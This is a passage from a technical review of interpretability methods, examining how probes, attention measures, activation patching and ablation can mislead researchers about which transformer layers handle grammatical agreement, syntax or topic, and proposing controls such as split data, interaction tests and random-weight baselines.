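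The measure may also underrate erasure. It counts an erasure as complete only if the validation probe gives singular and plural equal probabilities. But the probe was trained only on unedited hidden states, so it may strongly favor one of the two when given an unfamiliar state, even if that state contains no information about number. Training a new probe on the edited states would show directly whether the information is still there.

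A random control should use as many directions as the edit it is compared with and move the hidden state as far. Hao and Linzen edited words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions, which did not make BERT worse at predicting them. Editing the same words along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8. This suggests that the number directions carry little information besides grammatical number, but the two edits may have differed in size. A word without number may have only a small component along the number directions, so reversing that component would barely move the hidden state.

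The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods for finding where a model represents a given variable. Distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the hidden state. The benchmark scores a method by whether its swaps change the output as predicted. Distributed alignment search is trained to do exactly this, so part of its advantage comes from the scoring. MIB's tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions but not subject-verb agreement, so the ranking may differ for grammar.

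## Why an intervention can point to the wrong layer

Researchers can misjudge whether a layer matters for a task when they rely, as they usually do, on whether intervening there changes the output. An edit at layer 5 can change the output by damaging the model or replacing its whole input, even if layer 5 doesn't matter for the task. It can also change nothing when layer 5 does matter, because other layers make up for the layer's absence.

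### Patching an early layer

Patching the hidden states of all tokens has the same effect at every layer, because it amounts to swapping the prompts.

If the patch leaves out some tokens, the effect is usually largest in the early layers. After layer 1, the unpatched tokens have received very little information from the others, so they receive the new content in every later layer. By layer 25, they already hold the relevant information from the original prompt. The effect can therefore peak early even if the decisive processing happens much later.

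*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) probably has this problem. GPT-4 rewrote requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more hedges such as "maybe", more questions such as "isn't it?" and more uses of "we", which earlier research associates with women. The other was more direct. Models tended to answer requests in the first style in simpler, less formal language.

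To find the layers responsible in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Van Koevering and Field copied activations from the direct prompt into the hedged one, one layer at a time, for 1,034 pairs. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each patch shifted the next-token probabilities. The average shift was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. A linear probe for the style was most accurate at layer 5, with a score of 0.988. They conclude that both results point to the early layers.

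The agreement between patching and the probe is weak evidence because both profiles are nearly flat, so they would seem to agree about almost any layer. The patching effect at layer 22 is still 83 per cent of the effect at layer 0, and the probe's accuracy stays above 0.960 from layer 1 to the top layer. If the patches had covered every token, the effect would have been identical at all layers, so its decline suggests that some tokens kept their original states. That could happen because the two prompts often differ in length.

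The probe result also has a problem. The hedged email prompts contained 9.0 hedges on average and the direct ones 3.3, so a linear probe on the averaged word vectors should have found a difference at the input embedding. Its accuracy there was only 0.50, which is chance.

Comparing each patch with a full prompt swap would show how much of the effect comes from replacing the input. Any two requests differ in more than style, so a second control would patch between two prompts in the same style. Patching one token position at a time, or only the update that a layer adds, would reveal more about individual layers.

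### Activations outside the normal range

Mean ablation and other edits can produce a hidden state that never occurs when the model processes real text. Later layers may then respond to this unusual state rather than to the intended change.

Van Koevering and Field also pushed layer 5 along the direction that separates the two styles. A push of 15 units towards the hedged style produced hedges. A push of 15 units the other way produced formatting errors and place names instead of direct language. At 30 units in either direction, the model repeated fragments such as "you, you, you". All four pushes changed the output, but only the first did so in the intended way.

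General damage to a model can make some layers look specialised. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed a 40-layer model with noise while it named pictures. Disturbing layer 0 reduced average accuracy to 20.2 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for layer 39. Semantic errors, such as naming a related object, came mainly from disturbing layers 17 to 29, and invented words mainly from strong noise in layers from about 28 upwards. These results alone don't establish that layers 17 to 29 handle word meaning.

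*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) gives a different explanation. It sorted the results by the flatness of the model's output distribution, meaning how evenly the model spread its probability. In early, middle and late layers alike, answers were mostly correct at low flatness, semantic errors appeared as flatness rose, and invented words and missing answers took over at the highest levels. The layer affected only how much a disturbance flattened the distribution.

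Noise at certain layers may cause semantic errors because it does a moderate amount of damage, even if those layers don't specialise in semantics. To test for specialisation, researchers could adjust the noise at each layer until the overall damage is equal across layers, then compare the kinds of error.

### Self-repair

Later layers can partly undo an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 prompts to be completed with a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is the change in that score when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt.

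For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though an ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt the layers above. When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 added much more to the score than before. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less after the ablation.

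In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 1 point lowers the score by only about 0.3 points. Direct effect and compensation were most closely correlated at layer 23 of 32, where one accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the other. Layers that contribute more therefore tend to receive more compensation, which makes ablation a poor way to rank them.

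McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to show that a null result can have opposite explanations. Let x be a layer's contribution, which normally equals u, and let f be the response of later layers:

y = x + f(x)

Suppose a layer writes x, which is normally u and becomes 0 when the layer is removed. Later layers add f(x), so the output is y = x + f(x). If f(x) = −x, later layers erase whatever the layer writes, and y is always 0. If f(u) = 0 and f(0) = u, later layers replace the layer's contribution when it is missing, and y is always u. Removing the layer changes nothing in either case, even though it normally supplies the answer in the second case and never influences the output in the first.

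Self-repair can also distort a layer profile by making interventions near the top look more damaging, since few later layers can compensate, as with the late peak in amnesic probing. Measuring direct effects alone doesn't solve the problem, because early layers in Chinchilla had large total effects but almost no direct ones. Researchers need to measure both total and direct effects, and they can also hold later layers at their original outputs so they can't compensate.

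Newer open models show a related pattern even without an ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, which means that if two neighbouring updates have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so ablation results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer families.

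Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's update before the next layer read it. When they doubled the update, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer wrote something similar to the missing update, especially in the earlier layers. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use, and that this response may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections.

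### Redundant layers and hidden steps

Two layers can also do the same job. In an invented example, layers 10 and 14 can each send a plural signal of strength 4 to the position where the model predicts "are" or "is". A later layer uses at most 4 units of the combined signal, and the logit difference in favour of "are" is the amount it uses minus 1. In the redundant version, both layers always send the signal. In the self-repair version, layer 14 sends it only if layer 10 has not.

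| Layers removed | Signals from 10 and 14, redundant version | Signals from 10 and 14, self-repair version | Logit difference in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 4 and 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 | 3 |
| 14 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 3 |
| 10 and 14 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | −1 |

In both versions, removing either layer alone has no effect, but removing both makes the model prefer "is". The output is also the same, so only the signals inside the model show whether layer 14 is normally active. Philosophers call it overdetermination if both layers are normally active, and preemption if layer 14 becomes active only when the other layer is removed.

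Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that tests of single components will systematically miss such causes. Testing every combination is impractical, since 32 layers form 496 pairs and more than 4 billion possible sets. As a compromise, he suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time. In the example, however, ablating any one layer has an effect of 0, so the search would have no basis for starting with layer 10 or 14. His other suggestion, which resembles denoising, works better here because adding the plural signal from either layer to a run that lacks both would raise the logit difference from −1 to 3.

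It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet shown fully simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. Preemption has better support because the Hydra effect is an example of it.

Measuring only the final output can also miss early steps of a computation. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, syntax at layer 5 of a language model could affect coreference at layer 15, which could in turn affect the output, even if editing the syntax doesn't change the output.

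Mueller found such a gap in the six-layer model Pythia-70M. An earlier analysis of how the model continues numbered lists had traced the next number to a feature in layer 3, but not to anything that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the predicted token. This revealed detectors for individual numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. To test whether a later stage of the pipeline uses an earlier one, researchers should therefore measure the later stage directly as well as the output.

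### Dormant directions

Distributed alignment search can find a dormant direction, which affects the output only when someone edits it. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023, this happens when the search combines a direction that carries the information but doesn't affect later layers with one that can affect them but normally stays constant.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and in normal text it is (1, 0) for a plural subject and (−1, 0) for a singular one. Later layers ignore the first number. They use the second, and would treat a −1 there as a sign of a singular subject.

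A search for an effective direction might find (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two. Swapping the component along this direction from the singular state into the plural one gives

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, so the model chooses "is". But copying the entire singular state gives (−1, 0), which has no effect because later layers ignore the first number. The partial swap can therefore wrongly suggest that this layer supplies the subject's grammatical number. A partial swap that works much better than the complete one is suspicious. Researchers can also remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and check whether the swap still works.

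Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in GPT-2 small, which they tested on choosing the right name in sentences about two people, and in the much larger GPT-2 XL, which they tested on recalling facts.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also cover some intuitively correct explanations. They attributed the cases in GPT-2 to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the swaps. Their first point is a fair objection to rejecting a result only because its direction has an unused part. But the invented example still shows that success on new sentences does not rule out a misleading result, since the same swap would work on every sentence with those two states.

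### Maps that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map to match a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the subject's number, with directions in the hidden state. Nonlinear maps could also capture any properties that models encode nonlinearly, but in 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match almost any model to almost any algorithm.

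In this test, the map translates a hidden state into the algorithm's variables, the researcher changes one variable, and the inverse of the map translates the result back into a hidden state. If every input produces a different hidden state, a flexible enough map can treat each one separately. For "The keys to the cabinet", it can label the state "plural". When the researcher changes the label to "singular", its inverse can return any state from which the model happens to predict "is". The map then performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the model.

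Sutter and colleagues also showed this with language models that had random weights. Their maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on choosing the right name in sentences about two people, although the models themselves could not do the task.

Probes have the same problem, since a perfect probe could extract a property from the hidden states of a whole sentence at any layer. An unrestricted map could succeed at many layers, so its success would not show which layer handles the property. Keeping the map linear avoids this extreme case but assumes that the model encodes the property linearly. A practical check is to fit the same kind of map to a model with random weights. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is weak evidence about what that model has learned.

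### Sensitivity, responsibility and repair

A layer whose hidden states change a lot when the input changes is not necessarily the one responsible for an error. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested this by adding typos, scanning errors, homophones and similar mistakes to maths word problems. They measured a layer's sensitivity as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its average hidden states for the clean and altered prompts. They measured its causal responsibility by copying its clean hidden state into the altered run and counting how many of the failed problems the model then solved.

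| Model | Failures recovered by patching all layers | Correlation between sensitivity and responsibility across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.39 |

Patching all layers at once should restore the correct answer nearly every time, so a low figure in the middle column suggests the patches did not work properly. Labiosa and colleagues require at least 80 per cent, so they count only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B as confirmed.

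The evidence for these striking negative correlations is weak, because neighbouring layers give such similar results that each model provides only about three to five independent data points. Even with five points, a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance one time in 60, so the reported p-values below 0.001 are hard to believe.

For Llama-3-8B, the correlation may also result largely from how patching works. The effect of the typos on its hidden states grows with depth, while the effect of patching shrinks. A clean hidden state near the bottom also corrects everything above it, but a patch near the top leaves the errors in all the layers below, and the model can read from those layers again as it writes its answer. The correlation of −0.88 for Phi-3.5 is more puzzling, because Labiosa and colleagues describe both the model's sensitivity and its patching effects as highest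 in the early layers.

The layer where a patch restores the right answer also need not be the best one to modify permanently. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that patching results did not help in choosing which feed-forward layer to edit when replacing a fact stored in a model. Mueller suggests that this may be partly because single interventions miss some causes. Makelov and colleagues proposed that some edits succeed through dormant directions, which would let the edits work in layers that do not store the fact.

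Labiosa and colleagues asked the same question about typos. They trained adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, in different groups of layers, usually five at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy on altered problems, in percentage points:

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Worst group | Deepest group | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 | −8.6 |
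| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Patching was a poor guide to where an adapter would help, but it did not reliably identify the worst place for one either. Labiosa and colleagues go further than their table supports when they conclude that the layers singled out by their diagnostics are the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, but adapters there did much less harm than at layers 10 to 14. In Llama-3-8B, patching peaked at layer 1, while the worst results came from higher layers. When they retrained the adapters and added layers 10 to 14 to the Llama test, accuracy fell by 12.2 points with adapters at those layers.

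The paper attributes the harm to a cascade, in which an adapter at an early layer disturbs all the layers above it, even on clean prompts. Earlier adapters did cause more disturbance in its measurements, but the amount of disturbance can't be the whole explanation, because adapters at layers 0 to 4, the earliest group, did not do the most harm in any model.

A patch supplies the exact clean hidden state for one prompt, whereas an adapter has to apply a single learned correction to every prompt, including those that need none.

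## Joining the three methods into one test

Probes, attention metrics and interventions can all point to the wrong layer, but usually for different reasons. If researchers plan the three tests together and run them on the same sentences, disagreements between the results can help identify the cause of the error.

### The steps in order

Suppose someone claims that layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3.1 8B handle subject-verb agreement and layers 18 to 24 handle the topic of a text. A combined test could have eight steps:

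1. State the predictions. For each property and range of layers, write down what each method should find and which results would count against the claim.
2. Build minimal pairs that all three methods can use. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" supply the labels for a probe, the tokens between which to measure attention, and the two runs for patching. The pairs for topic should match them in length and in the distance between the relevant words.
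3. Split the material in half, with different nouns, verbs and sentence patterns in each half.
4. On one half, fix the layers from probe and attention data, using a rule chosen in advance. For example, take the seven adjacent layers over which probe accuracy at the last token rises most, provided that their heads also attend to the subject more than a fixed-position rule would predict, leaving out attention sinks.
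5. On the other half, intervene at those layers and measure the model's output.
6. Repeat the intervention with an unrelated property, with an equally wide range of other layers, and with random edits of the same size.
7. Correct for the number of layers tested.
8. Repeat everything on models from other families.

Splitting the material prevents circular analysis, which is using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn that this makes noise look like an effect. Suppose none of the 32 layers matters and each estimated effect has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 32 estimates will average about 4 points. Measuring that layer again on new sentences would give an average of 0.

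Edits that involve training, such as distributed alignment search, need to be tested on new kinds of sentences as well as new words. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) points out that such methods can overfit, and that earlier studies of syntax have not checked for this sufficiently.

Correcting for the number of tests matters when researchers test every layer separately. With 32 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 per cent. Makin and Orban de Xivry cite a demonstration in which a brain scan of a dead salmon showed "active" regions until the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0016. That is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers tend to give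 similar results. A single test of one range of layers, fixed in advance, needs no correction.

### What each combination of results means

| Outcome | Results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Readable but not used | A probe succeeds, but editing the property leaves the output unchanged | The hidden states contain the property. The output may not depend on it there, or the edit may have missed it, or self-repair may have hidden the effect |
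| Used but not linearly readable | A linear probe fails, but changing the property has a specific effect on the output | The output depends on the property at this point, probably in a nonlinear form |
| Attended to but not used | Heads attend to the relevant word, but redirecting them has little effect | The heads follow the relation, but the model can get the answer without them |
| All agree | The property is readable, heads gather it, and changing it changes the output | All three claims hold for the tokens, sentences and models tested. The layers may still not be specialised for the property |

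A conclusion of "not used" always relies on a null result, so it needs a confidence interval. An interval from −1 to +1 point supports the conclusion, whereas one from −10 to +12 points leaves the question open.

Comparisons across models show a related gap between what probes can read and what models use. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) applied syntax probes to each model, took the layer where each probe did best, and tested whether the probe's accuracy explained how well the model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. None of the three probes had a statistically significant effect. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to grammatical behaviour, although a correlation across models does not show that any one model ignores the syntax in its hidden states.

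Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 small that reliably attend from a verb to its subject. They used phrases such as "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming" (if the flower is the subject) or "made" (if the bed is). They forced all four heads to attend only to "bed" when updating "is", then calculated

subject preference = (p − p_bed) / (p_flower − p_bed)

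Here p is the probability of "blooming" when the only options are "blooming" and "made". The other two terms are the same probability after "The bed is" and "The flower is". A preference of 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject, and 0 means it treats the bed as the subject.

The average preference fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Timkey and Linzen also redirected random sets of four other heads. On this measure, the random heads had a larger effect than the syntactic ones in 12.3 per cent of resamples, too often to count the syntactic heads as special. On a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, the random heads had a larger effect in 3.5 per cent of resamples. That is below a 5 per cent threshold but above the 2.5 per cent threshold that a simple correction for using two measures would set.

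The syntactic heads evidently contribute, since the preference fell by 0.22, so "attended to but not needed" would describe the result better than "not used". The intervention also changed only the information that reached the verb's position directly. Lasri and colleagues found that in BERT much of the information about number reaches the verb through other tokens, and GPT-2 may have similar indirect paths.

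### When agreement adds little

Three tests that agree are better evidence than one only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a confound has a 20 per cent chance of producing the predicted result in any one test. If the three chances are independent, it will produce that result in all three tests 0.8 per cent of the time. If the confound always affects all three in the same way, it will do so 20 per cent of the time, as often as in a single test, so the extra tests add no evidence.

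The distance between words, already a problem for probes and attention metrics separately, could confound all three methods at once. If the discourse examples link words much further apart than the syntactic examples do, patching may also show that the information takes more layers to arrive. All three methods would then place discourse after syntax, even if the model treated both the same way at equal distances.

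Methods can also share data. If researchers edit a hidden state along a probe's direction and measure the result with the same probe, a flaw in the probe affects both steps. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to decide which parts of a model to damage, and the effects of the damage depended on the classifier's training data. Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states, generalised better to other tasks.

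Because probes and some causal methods can both succeed on models with random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the model. This takes little compute and would catch an error that all three methods share. Randomising one block at a time would test claims about particular layers more directly. If the evidence for layers 6 to 12 remains after their weights are randomised, it cannot depend on what those layers learned.

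### Composite scores and passing every test

One way to combine the results is to turn each into a score from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Here are invented scores for two layers:

| Layer | Probe | Attention | Intervention | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The averages are equal, although intervening at layer 9 has almost no effect. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, layer 9 would score 0.725 and rank higher. A high probe score can therefore make up for a missing causal effect, even though the claim that the output depends on the layer requires one. The weights are also arbitrary, and researchers who choose them after seeing the results can change the ranking.

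The alternative is to require a layer to pass all three tests. If each test has a false positive rate of at most 5 per cent, so does the combination, because a layer that lacks one of the three properties will rarely pass the test for it. But real effects are easier to miss. If each test detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three detect it only 0.8³ = 51 per cent of the time.

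Requiring a layer to pass every test can also exclude layers that matter. A layer that encodes information nonlinearly would fail a linear probe, and one that works mainly through its feed-forward part could fail the attention test. In experiments on syntactic transformations, *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) attributed 65 per cent of the causal contribution to feed-forward layers and 35 per cent to attention, and found no single head that acted as a bottleneck.

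It therefore seems best to require only the tests that the claim depends on. A claim that layer 9 handles agreement requires an intervention, and the probe and attention results then help to explain how the layer does it. A composite score from the first half of the material could still help to choose candidate layers, since the intervention on the second half would reveal a bad choice.

### Why specificity needs an interaction

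A layer range can matter for agreement without being specialised for it. Here are invented losses of accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating early or late layers. The topic task is to choose the ending that fits a text's topic.

| Layers ablated | Agreement | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 25 |
| Late | 10 | 5 |

Someone who saw only the agreement column might conclude that the early layers handle agreement. But ablating them costs topic almost as much. The relevant quantity is the difference of differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

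(30 − 25) − (10 − 5) = 5 − 5 = 0

Ablating early layers lowers the score on each task by 20 points more than ablating late layers does. Both ablations lower the agreement score by 5 points more than the topic score, so neither range of layers is specialised for either task.

A common mistake is to test each effect separately. In this example, the late layers' effect of 10 points on agreement might be statistically significant and their effect of 5 points on topic might not be. That would not show that the late layers are specialised for agreement, because the two effects may not differ significantly from each other. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* illustrates the error with p-values of 0.009 and 0.011, which are nearly the same although only the first is significant at a threshold of 0.01.

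The mistake is common in other sciences. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles that claimed such effects and found that 111 had tested females and males separately and compared the p-values. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* tells brain researchers to show a significant interaction whenever they claim that regions differ. It makes sense to require the same for claims that layers differ.

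Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a single effect because an interaction combines four measurements. If each of the four has an independent standard error of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of √(4 × 2²) = 4 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take four times as many examples.

The result can also depend on the scale. In the table, ablating early layers damages agreement 3 times as much as ablating late layers, and topic 5 times as much. If damage were compared as ratios, the early layers would look specialised for topic. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

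A double dissociation avoids this problem. Suppose early ablation lowers the agreement score by 30 points and the topic score by 5, while late ablation lowers agreement by 10 and topic by 25. The interaction is (30 − 5) − (10 − 25) = 40 points. Early ablation reduces the agreement score more than late ablation does, and late ablation reduces the topic score more, on any scale that preserves the order of the losses.

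Even a double dissociation does not prove that a model has separate modules. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by damaging, to different degrees, a small network that had no separate modules, as Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*.

Roll and colleagues zeroed weights at each layer of five models with about 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Another language model scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Missing function words and very short sentences were most common after damage to the lowest layers. Unclear meaning also appeared mainly after damage to early layers. False starts and substituted sounds were most common when the damage was about 60 per cent of the way up the layers.

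Roll and colleagues found that symptoms of the same type had more similar depth profiles (an average correlation of 0.52) than symptoms of different types (0.23). They tested this difference directly, so depth probably affects the kind of error. But their map of symptoms by layer scales each symptom between its own minimum and maximum, so a symptom that rises from 1 to 2 per cent would look as strong as one that rises from 1 to 40 per cent. The map shows where each symptom peaks, but an interaction test would need the original rates.

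Both kinds of symptom appeared early, so the order does not fit the popular summary of syntax early and meaning late. The effects were also hard to find in larger models. Damaging a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters produced no detectable symptoms.

### Phases in 13 models

In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) combined structural probes with activation patching. They tested 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They studied phases, which in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist theory are sections of a sentence that the grammar completes and then largely closes off.

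The comparison covers three kinds of question. The last column gives the range, across models, of the median change in the probe's distance between the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb ("eat" or "ate").

| Embedded clause | Example | Phase boundaries that "what" crosses | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 1 | Baseline |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
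| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 3 | −0.10 to −0.29 |

The baseline distance is between 2 and 3. Chen and Chin trained the probes on distances in Universal Dependencies trees, where the subject links directly to the verb in all three sentences. A probe that recovered only those distances would find no difference between the sentences. The number of words between the subject and verb cannot explain the finite result either, because the two are adjacent in both the bare and the finite clause.

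Chen and Chin suggest that words inside the same phase have more similar representations. In the finite clause, one phase contains both words, which should make their representations more similar. But a phase boundary also separates the words, as in the infinitival clause, which should make their representations less similar. Phase theory does not determine which effect is stronger, so the account could also have explained an increase.

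A control experiment used "expect" for both the infinitival and the finite clause, as in "What did she expect he ate?". The distance was again larger in the infinitival clause in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. However, only that clause has "to" between the two words, and this extra word could explain the difference. The more surprising finding, that finite clauses bring the words closer than bare ones, did not hold in four of the models.

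The probe results cannot tie either effect to particular layers, because both effects appear in most layers of every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the finite effect was significant in 26 of 32 layers and the infinitival effect in all 32. Across the models, the finite effect appeared in 64 to 95 per cent of layers and the infinitival effect in 55 to 100 per cent.

For the causal test, Chen and Chin copied the hidden state of a main verb such as "think" into a sentence with a verb such as "expect", and the reverse. They made the change in the lowest layers and measured distances further up. If the models represent phases, a finite verb should increase the distance from "what" to the embedded subject and reduce the distance from that subject to its verb. An infinitival verb should do the opposite. These are the changes in Llama 3.1 8B:

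| Change | "What" to embedded subject | Embedded subject to verb |
|---|---|---|
| Finite verb into infinitival sentence | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| Infinitival verb into finite sentence | −0.41 | +0.49 |

All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. If the signs were random but the two rows always mirrored each other, about 3 models would show the full pattern, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Swaps between two verbs of the same class changed the distances by 0.08 or less in 11 models and by at most 0.17 in the other two.

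Patching one word in the lowest layers is almost the same as replacing it in the prompt, so some of the patched runs resemble ungrammatical questions such as "What did she think him to eat?". But ungrammaticality alone would probably change a distance in the same direction in both rows, so it does not explain why the distances changed in opposite directions.

Chen and Chin measured the causal effect at the layer with the largest difference in the unpatched sentences and at the layer on each side. This is better than choosing the layer with the largest causal effect. But they apparently used the same 1,000 sets of sentences to choose the layers and to measure the effect, and they reported the largest significant change within the three layers. Choosing the layers with half of the sets and measuring the effect with the other half would have removed any bias from this choice.

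Chen and Chin measured the effect in the three-layer band but intervened near the bottom of the model, so the experiment does not test whether the layers in the band handle phases. Testing that would require patching within the band and comparing the result with patches in other bands. Both the original and the causal results come from the same probes, and Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' output depends on this structure. The study gives good evidence that the main verb influences how later layers represent the embedded clause, but it does not locate that influence in a particular range of layers.

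### Direction and length in Pythia

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, report a double dissociation between two ways of disturbing a hidden state. One changes its length and the other rotates it while keeping its length. To compare them fairly, Vardhan and Teja moved the hidden state the same distance, δ, in both cases:

scaling factor = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

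rotation angle = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

For a hidden state of length 20 and δ = 5, this means multiplying it by 1.25 or 0.75, or rotating it by about 14 degrees in a random direction. They applied the changes to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. These are the results for δ = 5:

| Disturbance | Increase in next-token loss | Drop in agreement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
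| Rotation | 3.76 | 1.6 points |
| Change of length | 0.70 | 20.4 points |

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 4.11 before the changes. Agreement accuracy was 89.5 per cent on 200 minimal pairs. Rotation harmed general prediction more than changing the length did, but changing the length harmed agreement more. Because the order of the two changes reverses between the columns, it does not matter that the columns use different units.

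Part of the difference in loss comes from the architecture. Layer normalisation rescales each hidden state to a standard size before the attention and feed-forward parts process it. Multiplying the state by 1.25 therefore hardly changes their input, but rotating it does.

The agreement result is harder to explain. Rotation raised perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600, yet the model chose the right verb almost as often as before. The random choice between lengthening and shortening may be the cause. If the two sentences of a minimal pair received different changes, the resulting difference in their probabilities could hide the small difference due to grammar. Applying the same change to both sentences would rule this out.

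Vardhan and Teja also measured attention. Rotation raised attention entropy by 0.129 nats in Pythia-410M and changing the length raised it by 0.025. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, rotation slightly lowered it. They then disturbed the model again but restored the original attention outputs, and in a separate run the original outputs of layer normalisation. The table gives the share of the added loss that each repair removed in Pythia-410M, in per cent:

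| Disturbance | Attention restored | Normalisation restored |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 28.4 | 13.7 |
| Change of length | 15.2 | 29.9 |

The interaction is (28.4 − 15.2) − (13.7 − 29.9) = 29.4 points. This supports the view that direction matters more for attention and length more for normalisation, but each repair leaves at least 70 per cent of the damage unexplained.

The pattern did not hold in other families. In both Pythia models, restoring attention removed more of the damage from rotation than from changes of length, but in OPT-1.3B it removed 27.0 per cent of the damage from rotation and 34.4 per cent of the damage from changes of length. In TinyLlama-1.1B, even the effect on loss reversed, and small changes of length did about five times as much damage as rotations.

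Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation is responsible, because TinyLlama uses a simpler one. That would not explain OPT, which uses the same type as Pythia. Both types also cancel a change of length. The size of the disturbance may matter more. A δ of 2 is about a tenth of the length of a hidden state in Pythia-410M, but it could be a much larger share in TinyLlama. If δ exceeds the length, the formula gives a negative scaling factor and reverses the state's direction. Setting δ as a fixed share of the length would make the models easier to compare.

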